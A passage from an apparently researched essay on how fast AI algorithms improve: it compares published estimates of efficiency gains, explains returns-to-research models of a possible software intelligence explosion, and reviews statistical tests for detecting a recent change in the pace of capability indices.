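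Gundlach estimates that improvements in data quality have given a 2–4× gain since 2019, holding the amount of data fixed. The total effect looks nearer 10× in some comparisons with GPT-2, but he thinks much of this came from using data better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and a larger dataset of similar quality would have helped even without better filtering.

### Byrnes's breakdown

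In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes draws on both accounts and sorts the changes since 2018 by what they did.

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, optimisers | Probably under 10×, beyond the Transformer and rebalancing |
| Longer context | Forms of attention that need less memory | Very important, size unknown |
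| Fitting the software to the hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Large at first, then reaches a ceiling |
| Training data | Expert-written text, synthetic text, distillation | Raises benchmark scores, size unknown |
| Changes that are hard to express as efficiency | Reinforcement learning, long reasoning, images | Important, but not part of the exponential trends |

Byrnes's estimate of under 10× in roughly eight years is at most about 1.3× a year, far below the usual 3×. He allows up to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× for inventions they left out. As a check, he divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6× for cheaper hardware, 8× for better data, 5× for learning algorithms and 2.5× for software optimisation. The 600 comes from actual training costs, but the division is his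 guess, and he says that he didn't examine it closely.

One commenter on the post listed 15 techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the experiments had not covered, and said that an optimiser called Muon gave a gain of about 2× by itself. Wen and colleagues found a much smaller gain. A coauthor of the paper replied that it covers only 2012 to mid-2023, so most of the listed techniques were outside its scope. The commenter also collected figures for how fully large training runs use their chips, from 30% in 2019 to between 38% and 55% in 2024. These figures support Byrnes's view that software optimisation has a ceiling.

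Another commenter thought reinforcement learning does belong in the efficiency figures, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. That seems right for estimates that use benchmarks.

### What each account explains badly

Ho and colleagues base their estimate on models' loss on fixed collections of text. A dataset full of mathematics problems and exam questions can greatly improve a model's benchmark scores without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia articles. Better data are therefore a weak explanation for the 22,000× figure, as Byrnes and a commenter on Millidge's essay point out. Steeper scaling curves explain it better. Like the coauthor who replied to Byrnes's critics, another coauthor limited the claim, commenting on Millidge's essay that the paper doesn't try to explain improvements in capabilities more broadly. This coauthor also rejected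 the idea that data must account for whatever gap remains.

Scale-dependent gains are a much worse explanation for the catch-up rates that Scher measured from 2023 to 2025. In those series, each record-setting model used less compute than the one before, and an invention that works best at large scale should help less as compute falls. Nearly all the models were also already Transformers. Better data, distillation and post-training are more plausible causes of a 16-fold yearly fall in compute. Ho writes in an essay for Epoch AI that frontier capabilities also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

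Better data does not easily explain the size of the gains. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Patel and Han found a gain of only 1.57× a year from public recipes and datasets together. Private data may be much better, but there is no public measurement of how much better.

Ho illustrates the difficulty with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. His best guess of 10× a year implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two models' algorithms don't look very different. He thinks data and scale both played a large part, but isn't convinced that either can account for a gain that large.

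A history of scale-dependent gains also doesn't establish that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes DeepSeek's most important innovations as working best at scale, and also concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the three largest advances it identified had all started at tiny scale. An innovation can be most useful in a large training run even if someone first found it in a small one.

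Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods suited to large runs because budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small ones, as some academic groups already do. Nobody has observed the leading laboratories under such a constraint, so the historical record can't separate the contribution of researchers from that of larger budgets. Models of automated research in which all progress comes from research effort may therefore overstate what more effort would achieve.

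## Relating progress to research effort

AI companies find better methods partly by hiring more researchers and giving them more computers for experiments. To estimate how much the extra effort helps, analysts combine a rate of algorithmic progress with data on how fast research inputs grew. This gives the returns to research, $r$, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If one doubling of this input makes methods four times as efficient, $r$ is 2.

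### The idea production function

Most of this work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for whole economies:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency $A$. For AI training, $A$ is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. $I$ is research input, such as the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant for their overall productivity.

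The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly the rate of progress depends on the amount of research effort at a given moment. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas are to find as efficiency improves. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces.

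Economists call this a semi-endogenous model. Growth comes from research, but when $\beta$ is positive, steady growth requires ever more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues describe US growth this way, as falling research productivity multiplied by a rising number of researchers.

If efficiency and research input both grow at constant rates, $g_A$ and $g_I$, the right side of the equation must also stay constant. That requires $\lambda g_I = \beta g_A$, so

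$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}.$$

US productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research input grew 5.15%, so $r$ was about 0.27. Growth in AI is much faster, so one has to divide the logarithms of the yearly growth factors instead of the growth rates. If research input doubles and efficiency triples every year, $r = \ln 3/\ln 2 \approx 1.6$.

| Yearly progress | Input grows 2× a year | Input grows 3× a year | Input grows 4× a year |
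|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2× | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

If inputs double every year, Ho's 80% interval for progress, 2× to 50× a year, gives an $r$ between 1.0 and 5.6. In his essay for Epoch AI, he writes that moving from the older estimate of 3× a year to his best guess of 10× should raise $r$ "several-fold". With the same input data, $r$ rises only by a factor of 2.1, but that is enough to move many estimates from below 1 to above it.

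### Why a value of 1 matters

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then $I$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if $r$ is greater than 1.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If $r$ is 2, the next two doublings take 4.2 and 3 months. If $r$ is 1, every doubling takes six months. If $r$ is 0.5, the next two take one and two years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes this as a contest between a positive feedback loop and diminishing returns. A "software intelligence explosion" is the case in which the feedback loop outweighs diminishing returns without any growth in hardware.

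For $r = 2$, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings within 21 months, so it must break down at some point. Ho and Whitfill (2025) object in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the equation sets no hard limit on how much research can happen at once. Even infinitely many excellent researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

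Strictly speaking, the threshold also applies only to the efficiency of running AI systems, which determines how many AI researchers can run on a given number of chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that much of the available data measures other quantities, such as training efficiency. An $r$ above 1 for training efficiency is therefore only indirect evidence that automated research would accelerate.

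### Estimates for chess engines and other software

Erdil and colleagues estimated $r$ for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in computing time, counting every 100 rating points as about one doubling. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of game tests developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

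Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so dividing the two gives an $r$ of 2.4. But fitting the full equation to the two series, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing growth rates works well when both series grow steadily, or when $\lambda$ is large. Neither was true here, since Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when it adopted a small neural network, and the fitted $\lambda$ was only 0.39.

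For the other four kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They counted the authors who published on each subject and used Bayesian inference, starting from a very wide range of possible values and narrowing it with a single observation.

| Software | Data on efficiency | Estimated $r$ (90% interval) | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 255 measurements | 0.83 (roughly 0.6–1.1) | 2.4 |
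| Computer vision | Doubling every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubling every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Doubling every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Doubling every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |

Only the interval for logic solvers lies wholly above 1, and its data are weak. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from hardware's usual two-year doubling time and another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate than to the other four, which seems right given the data. However, chess developers may run more tests because the project is going well, in which case testing contributes less to progress than it appears to.

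*GATE (2025)*, a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, summarises these results as returns of about 1.25 for software. That is a reasonable middle value, but using it alone leaves out most of the uncertainty in the results.

### Measuring research input at AI companies

For language models, Ho and Whitfill first measured research effort by the number of published papers, which gave a central estimate above 1. This count misses research in neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that draws heavily on computer vision research.

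They then tried inputs at OpenAI since late 2022. Spending on compute had grown about 3.7× a year and staff about 2.3×. To combine them, they used a standard result from economics. If a company spends its budget efficiently, the effect of a 1% increase in an input is proportional to that input's share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had 1 billion dollars for research compute and 700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59%. A broader calculation gave 75%, and they settled on 67%. With efficiency growing 3× a year,

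$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96,$$

where the growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly factors. Moving the compute share anywhere between 59% and 75% changes the result by less than 0.04. Changing the rate of progress to 2× or 10× a year gives 0.6 or 2.0.

OpenAI also uses ideas from outside the company. Including academic research in the inputs would probably lower their growth rate and raise $r$. But Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from outside the large companies may be less useful because they don't always work at frontier scale.

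The weight on compute affects the estimate of $r$ more when it comes from a different kind of organisation. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) modelled decades of papers, patents and benchmark results with a capital share of 20%, taken from payroll data for US research organisations. Using that share with the OpenAI figures would raise $r$ to about 1.2. A 20% share is a poor fit for a company that spends more on research compute than on salaries, but it may suit the earlier, academic part of a long progress series.

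### What two smooth trends cannot separate

The growth rates of efficiency and inputs determine only the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$. Values of $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ fit exactly as well as $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, since $r$ is 2 in both cases. In the automated case above, with a first doubling in six months, efficiency becomes infinite within 21 months under the first pair and within 38 months under the second. A forecaster who knew $r$ exactly would still have to assume a value of $\lambda$, as *GATE* does, to predict how fast progress accelerates.

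More years of data help only if the series fluctuate independently. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between US productivity and research input. This reduces 67 yearly observations to the equivalent of about three for estimating the two exponents separately. They could not rule out that the measured research input had no effect on productivity.

A delay between research and results also can't be detected in smooth data. If inputs double every year and take a year to affect efficiency, an analyst who ignores the delay uses inputs twice as large as those that produced the current progress. With $\lambda = 1$, this halves the estimate of $\theta$ and leaves $r$ unchanged.

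The ratio of growth rates is misleading after research input changes pace. Suppose that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and that research input and efficiency have both been doubling yearly until input starts to quadruple each year. In the next year efficiency grows only 2.5×, because its growth rate takes time to catch up. Dividing efficiency's growth rate by input's for that year gives an $r$ of 0.66, although the true value is still 1.

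Labour and experimental compute raise a similar problem. If both triple every year, combined input triples whatever their relative importance, so $r$ is easy to calculate. But the same data can't be used to estimate what would happen if AI multiplied the labour while compute stayed fixed. For example, with Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures and weights, fixing compute cuts the relevant returns from 0.96 to about 0.32 if labour can partly make up for missing compute. Progress would have had to exceed 30× a year for this lower figure to be above 1.

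Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which describes how easily labour replaces compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour can keep research growing on fixed compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

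Their simpler model gave an elasticity of 2.58. Another version assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, so experiments need more compute as models grow. It gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the first model, an explosion requires only that $r$ exceed 1. In the second, it also requires ideas to get *easier* to find as efficiency improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

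Their data can't show which model is right. They had no series for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is the second model's input. The one-third figure may be far off even for OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of its research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

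Evidence from the wider economy suggests a bottleneck, but a milder one than the second model implies. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated that the elasticity of substitution between research equipment and research labour in the US was 0.7–0.8 from 1968 to 2019.

### A baseline model of self-improving AI

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues add AI capabilities to Jones's equation. In their baseline model, training compute and algorithmic efficiency together determine how capable AI is, and capable AI then helps human researchers improve efficiency. They hold human labour and compute fixed and ask whether the growth rate of efficiency would still rise, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if

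$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how strongly capabilities respond to efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how strongly research effort responds to capabilities. The outcome depends on the product of the three terms, so partial automation can be enough, and full automation may not be.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple each year, so $r$ is 1. They use 6.5 for $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, from a regression of the Epoch Capabilities Index on the logarithm of training compute. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

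They had almost no direct evidence on that last effect. For a rough comparison, they took the 4× productivity gain that engineers at Anthropic reported from using Claude and spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% per point. They thought 4× was very likely too high, and concluded that AI was not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, although the effect of each point seemed to be growing.

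This conclusion is sensitive to the rate of progress. At 10× a year, with everything else the same, $r$ would be 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7% a point, which is less than 9%. The required gain depends on how many index points algorithms add each year, which would rise from about 7 to 15. But changing the rate alone isn't quite fair, because analysts who find faster algorithmic progress usually attribute less of the rise in capabilities to compute, and a smaller effect of compute would push the required gain back up.

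The input data also need to come from the same period as the progress estimate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left out this growth because their rate of progress came from a 2024 study and they didn't know what share of total spending went to that inference. No public data show what any laboratory spends on running AI for research.

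They also assume that AI labour improves algorithms in the same way as human labour. An experiment by METR gives some reason to doubt this. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human contributors fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, so they show little about research in general.

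*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes efficiency gains, which let more AI researchers run on the same chips, from capability gains, which increase the share of research tasks they can perform. Its simulations produce an intelligence explosion only when the returns on both exceed 1. The central estimates of these returns are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45–2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60–8.22), and both exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations.

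Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The model leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so the 49% figure is not an overall probability of an explosion.

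### When compute growth looks like a return to research

All these calculations treat measured efficiency as something that research produced. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues explain how this can go wrong if better algorithms need large training runs. The usual model is $C = A \times T$, where $C$ is an index of capabilities and $T$ is training compute, so analysts calculate efficiency as $C/T$. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues consider

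$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

in which an algorithm helps only as far as there is enough compute to use it.

Suppose algorithms are already good enough that $A$ is larger than $T$, so capabilities equal $T^2$. If compute grows 5× a year, $C$ grows 25×, and an analyst who divides $C$ by $T$ finds algorithmic progress of 5× a year. If research input doubles yearly, the analyst would calculate an $r$ of 2.3, although research contributed nothing during that period. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would stop growing too, even with a million AI researchers looking for better algorithms of the same kind.

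Nobody thinks AI is exactly like this, but a partial version could change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues as showing pretraining progress of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. If research input doubled yearly, $r$ would be 0.6 at the small-scale rate and 1.3 at the frontier rate. For research on fixed compute, the frontier rate is too high, and the small-scale rate may be too low because researchers were mainly trying to improve large runs. Gains from better training data complicate this further. Ho argues in his essay for Epoch AI that the compute bottleneck may be weaker for these gains, because AI systems might be able to build better training environments without larger training runs.

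## How short a change an averaged estimate can reveal

Whether an aggregate estimate can show a recent change in the pace of progress depends on how long a period it averages over, how many models it includes, and how widely those models scatter around the trend.

### How a burst disappears

Some estimates can't show a change of pace because they are based on a formula with a constant rate. For example, the trend that Ho and colleagues fitted would give a single yearly rate even if all the progress from 2012 to 2023 had happened in two of those years.

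Averaging hides short bursts as well. Suppose algorithms improve 3× a year, except for six months in which the logarithmic pace doubles, to 9× a year. The average yearly factor over a three-year window is

$$\exp\left(\frac{2.5 \ln 3 + 0.5 \times 2\ln 3}{3}\right) = 3^{7/6} \approx 3.6.$$

The halving time falls from 7.6 months to 6.5. The average is still well inside Ho and colleagues' original 95% interval of 1.8× to 6.3× a year, so an estimate that uncertain couldn't reveal the burst. To raise the three-year average to 6.3×, progress would have to run at about five times its normal pace for all six months, or roughly 260× a year.

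If the analyst fits a straight line, the timing of the burst also matters. When models come out evenly through the window, the slope of the line is a weighted average of the pace at each moment, with weight $6s(1-s)$, where $s$ runs from 0 at the start of the window to 1 at the end. In this example, a burst in the middle of the three years gives a fitted rate of 3.9× a year, but a burst in the last six months gives only 3.3×. The fit gives little weight to the latest months, which usually matter most to a forecaster.

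Release dates blur the timing further, because each new model makes months of research public at once. Suppose a developer releases models in January and July, and its algorithms normally improve 3× a year, or 1.7× between releases. If the July model is instead 2.3 times as efficient as the January one, progress may have run at 9× a year until the end of March and 3× afterwards, or the other way round, or at a steady 5.2× throughout. The data would be the same in each case. Models from other developers fill some of the gaps, but differences between developers add noise.

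### How precisely a few models determine a slope

Suppose $n$ models come out at even intervals over $T$ years, and their scores scatter around a straight line with standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard error of the fitted slope is $\sigma$ divided by the square root of $\sum (t_i - \bar{t})^2$, where $t_i$ are the release dates and $\bar{t}$ is their mean. For evenly spaced dates this sum is about $nT^2/12$, so

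$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sigma}{T}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}.$$

For the Epoch Capabilities Index, 2 points is a reasonable guess for $\sigma$. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 4.7 points wide for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies standard errors of about 0.9 and 1.4 points from measurement alone. Models also differ in their true distance from the trend, which adds to $\sigma$.

With six models, the standard error of the slope is then 2.8 points a year if they span one year, and 11.3 if they span three months. The frontier of the index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace doubled, the slope would increase by 15 points a year. With a year of data, that increase is more than five standard errors, so it would be obvious. With three months of data, it is only 1.3 standard errors, and the 95% interval around a measured slope of 30 would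 run from about 8 to 52. A test at the usual 5% level would miss the doubling about three times in four.

Six models in three months is also a generous assumption. Epoch AI lists only four record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and April 2025. At a rate of six a year, the formula gives the following waiting times for an 80% chance of detecting a lasting change at the 5% level:

| New pace (points a year, up from 15) | Time needed |
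|---|---|
| 30 | 8 months |
| 22.5 | 12 months |
| 18 | 23 months |
| 16.5 | 3 years |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the analyst knows $\sigma$, the old trend and the date of the change exactly, and errors in different models are independent. An error shared by all recent models, such as one caused by benchmarks that favour new training methods, doesn't shrink as more models come out.

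Doubling the length of the period halves the slope error, while doubling the number of models in the same period reduces it by only 29%. Economists have found something similar when testing whether two series share a long-run relationship. *Beauty and Ugliness of Aggregation over Time* (Mamingi, 2017) describes a study of US short-term and long-term interest rates in which 30 yearly observations were enough to find such a relationship, but 240 monthly observations over 20 years were not.

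An analyst can detect a change sooner by assuming that the new line starts where the old one ended. The slope error is then $\sigma\sqrt{3/n}/T$, half as large as before. If the pace doubles, new models should be nearly 4 points above the old trend after three months, which is easy to see with several models and a $\sigma$ of 2. But a one-off jump of 3 points at the start of those months, with no change in pace, would look like an extra 18 points a year.

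Ho, Denain and colleagues report more optimistic results from simulated data. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of pace within two or three months when all models accelerated, and larger accelerations slightly sooner. In reality, a change may start at one or two developers, and the estimated scores depend on which benchmarks go into the fit. The researchers suggest using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. That seems right, because an early warning can be useful even if we can't tell from it whether the change is a jump or a lasting one.

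### When averaging creates a pattern

Averaging can also make chance variation look like a lasting change. This follows from a result that *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (Working, 1960) proved for random walks, which are series whose successive changes are independent.

Let $u_t$ be the change in such a series in month $t$, and suppose an analyst averages the series over pairs of months. The change from the first pair to the second is

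$$\tfrac{1}{2}u_2 + u_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_4,$$

and the change from the second pair to the third is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u_4 + u_5 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_6.$$

Both contain $u_4$, so they tend to move together, with a correlation of 1/6. If each average covers $m$ months, the correlation is

$$\frac{m^2-1}{2(2m^2+1)},$$

which is 0.21 for quarterly averages and almost 0.25 for yearly ones.

Suppose monthly gains in algorithmic efficiency vary independently around a constant mean. An analyst who averages log efficiency by year will find that unusually fast years tend to be followed by other fast years, and could mistake this for momentum. Stock (1987), in *Temporal Aggregation and Structural Inference in Macroeconomics*, notes that a test on monthly averages of daily exchange rates can wrongly reject a random walk. The size of the error varies but can be large. When Crawley (2019), in *In Search of Lost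 Time Aggregation*, corrected for this problem in an influential study of household income and spending, one of the study's main estimates rose from 0.05 to 0.24.

Rolling averages produce even smoother series. If an analyst recalculates growth over the past twelve months every month, neighbouring figures share eleven of their twelve months, so they have a correlation of 0.92 even when monthly gains are independent. The six-month burst from the earlier example would raise this rolling rate for about 18 months, but the rate would peak at 5.2× a year instead of the true 9×. Twelve high readings in a row are therefore much weaker evidence than twelve independent ones.

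Notes from San José State University recommend using the value at a fixed date in each period instead of the average. This avoids Working's problem, but single values are noisier. Stock shows that averaging can distort short-run properties, such as how quickly firms adjust their inventories, while leaving long-run relationships between series intact.

### Searching for the date of a change

To test for a change at a date chosen in advance, an analyst can fit the data with one set of coefficients, then with separate sets before and after that date, and check whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain. Usually nobody knows the date, so the analyst tries many and picks the one that gives the strongest result, which makes false positives much more common. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Neighbouring dates give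 similar results, so trying 20 dates raises the false positive rate by less than this, but the increase is still large.

The sup-F test, also called the Quandt likelihood ratio (QLR) test, corrects for the search:

1. Choose a range of possible dates, usually leaving out the first and last 15% of the data.
2. Calculate the test statistic for a change at each date in this range.
3. Take the largest value.
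4. Compare it with the largest values that would arise by chance in data with no change.

In a test of whether one coefficient changed at a known date, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level in a large sample. If the date is instead found by searching the middle 70% of the data, the threshold rises to 8.68, according to Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. For two coefficients, it rises from 5.99 to 11.72. In both cases, a result that would have a p-value of 0.003 at a date chosen in advance is only just significant after the search.

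These thresholds assume large samples and explanatory variables whose distribution is stable over time. They therefore suit data on growth rates better than a line fitted against calendar time, where an analyst should simulate the thresholds instead. Even with suitable data, the standard thresholds can be unreliable in small samples. In *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) applied the test to about 200 quarters of US economic growth, allowing seven coefficients to change, and got a p-value of 0.008 from the standard thresholds. When he simulated data with no break to see how large the statistic could get by chance, the p-value rose to 0.106, so the result was no longer significant. Series of frontier AI models are much shorter than the series he used.

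Another approach is to use an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each coefficient. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of a fit with $k$ coefficients and a sum of squared errors $\text{SSE}$ is

$$n \ln(\text{SSE}/n) + k \ln n,$$

and the analyst chooses the fit with the lowest value. Adding a bend to a straight line takes two more coefficients, the change in slope and its date. With 20 models, the bend must therefore reduce the squared errors by at least 26% to be worth including. This discourages overfitting, but it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false positives, so a lower BIC isn't the same as statistical significance.

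Held-out prediction tests whether a curve can forecast data that the analyst didn't use to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including a straight line and a line with a bend. It fits each curve to the data up to some date, measures the curve's prediction errors over the next six months, then adds one more observation and repeats. It also interpolates between record-setting models to get daily values, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

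Curves that only fit noise tend to do badly in this test. But a curve with a recent bend can't score better than one without it until there are enough models after the bend both to fit the new slope and to check the curve's predictions. The test also needs enough data from before the bend. Epoch AI had only about a year of such data for one of its four measures, and warns that this left little statistical power to detect a bend.

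The date of a change can be uncertain even when the change itself is clear. Hansen found strong evidence that US economic growth became less volatile in the early 1980s. One standard method gave a 90% interval for the date from the second to the fourth quarter of 1983. Another method, designed to be more reliable for small changes, gave an interval from 1980 to 1993. Anyone who wants to attribute a change in AI progress to a particular invention or model release should therefore check how precisely the data determine the date.

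### Why the latest changes are hardest to confirm

Because the test leaves out the last 15% of the data, it can't look for a change in the final seven months of a four-year series of evenly spaced models. Excluding less data would give more false positives. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, simulated 54 years of monthly data with no break. The test found a break at the 5% level about 6% of the time when he excluded 15% at each end, and almost 9% of the time when he excluded 5%.

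*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) presents a test for changes followed by very few observations, possibly only one. The test checks whether the latest deviations from the fitted model are large compared with those in earlier stretches of the same length. With three new AI models and 17 earlier ones, there are only 15 such stretches, too few to show that a deviation that large is a one-in-twenty event. The test can also give a positive result when new AI models are more scattered but the average pace hasn't changed.

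To see how quickly this test detects real changes, van Norden ran simulations based on Canadian labour productivity, which grew about 1.4% a year. If the growth rate doubled, the test had an even chance of detecting the change after about a year and a half. Reaching the same chance took about five years for a 50% rise in the growth rate and less than a year for a tripling. AI capability indices have a stronger trend relative to their noise, so large changes should show up sooner. However, the simulations assumed that the analyst was testing the correct date.

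Van Norden then applied the test to the data as Canada's statistical agency had published them at the time. Evidence of a break often disappeared as new data arrived. The evidence for a change in early 1999 looked strong until May 2002, when a revision of the output figures removed it. In other cases, revisions produced evidence of a change several years later. Repeating the test with every data release also makes it more likely that a break will appear by chance. The same problems affect an analyst who checks an AI index after each new model, especially since each update can revise the scores of older models.

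Better data wouldn't fully solve this problem. *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) examined eight methods of estimating how far US output was above or below its long-run trend. It compared the estimates each method would have given at the time, from the 1960s to 1997, with those it gave once later data were available. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. For five of the methods, the original estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time.

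Revised output figures caused only a minor part of these errors. Most arose because it is hard to estimate a trend at the end of a series, where there are no later observations to show which way it is going. For example, a straight-line trend estimated during the 1975 recession put output far below normal. With later data, the same method gave a lower trend and put output in that recession close to normal. Adding inflation data didn't make the estimates more reliable, partly because the models then had more coefficients to estimate.

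US productivity growth slowed after 1973, but Orphanides and van Norden judged that an analyst couldn't reasonably have included a 1973 trend break until 1977. The later acceleration took about as long to recognise. Economists now usually date it to the mid-1990s, but a review cited by van Norden found that their estimates of long-run growth changed little until 1999.

Analysts of algorithmic progress must also estimate both the trend and recent departures from it using the same noisy data. They can estimate a long-run average from such data, and can sometimes detect a large, lasting change after a year or more. Epoch AI, for example, dated a near doubling in the pace of its index to April 2024 using data that included a model from November 2025. Analysts will rarely detect a fluctuation that lasts a few months unless it is very large or the noise is much smaller than in these examples. If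 $\sigma$ were 0.2 points instead of 2, six models over three months would determine the slope to within about 1.1 points a year. Benchmark scores from different developers are much less precise than that, but a single laboratory's measurements of loss on a fixed text might be precise enough.

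## Testing capability indices for a recent change of pace

On capability indices, the industry's best models appear to have started improving faster in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both changes look too large to be chance, but people disagree about what caused them, and a faster rise in an index doesn't by itself mean that algorithmic progress sped up.

### The acceleration of 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI. The recent pace is about 15 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 8.

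The record rose unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and thirteen months later the record was only 1.5 points higher. It then rose 15 points in eight months, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 setting the new record, and another 12 points in the next eleven months. Much of the acceleration therefore came in a single burst in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The pause before the burst is less certain, because GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 115 to 133.

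Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in models' time horizons, which grew 40% faster from October 2024. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Horizons grow exponentially, so analysts usually describe their pace by a doubling time, and 40% faster growth would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

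The choice of tasks noticeably affects this pace. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Growth was 22% faster on the new tasks, a difference more than half as large as the acceleration Epoch found. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

### Which curves predict best

In its April 2026 comparison of eight curves, Epoch AI tested whether an accelerating curve would have predicted later models' results better than a straight line. It ran the test on the capabilities index, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

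The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

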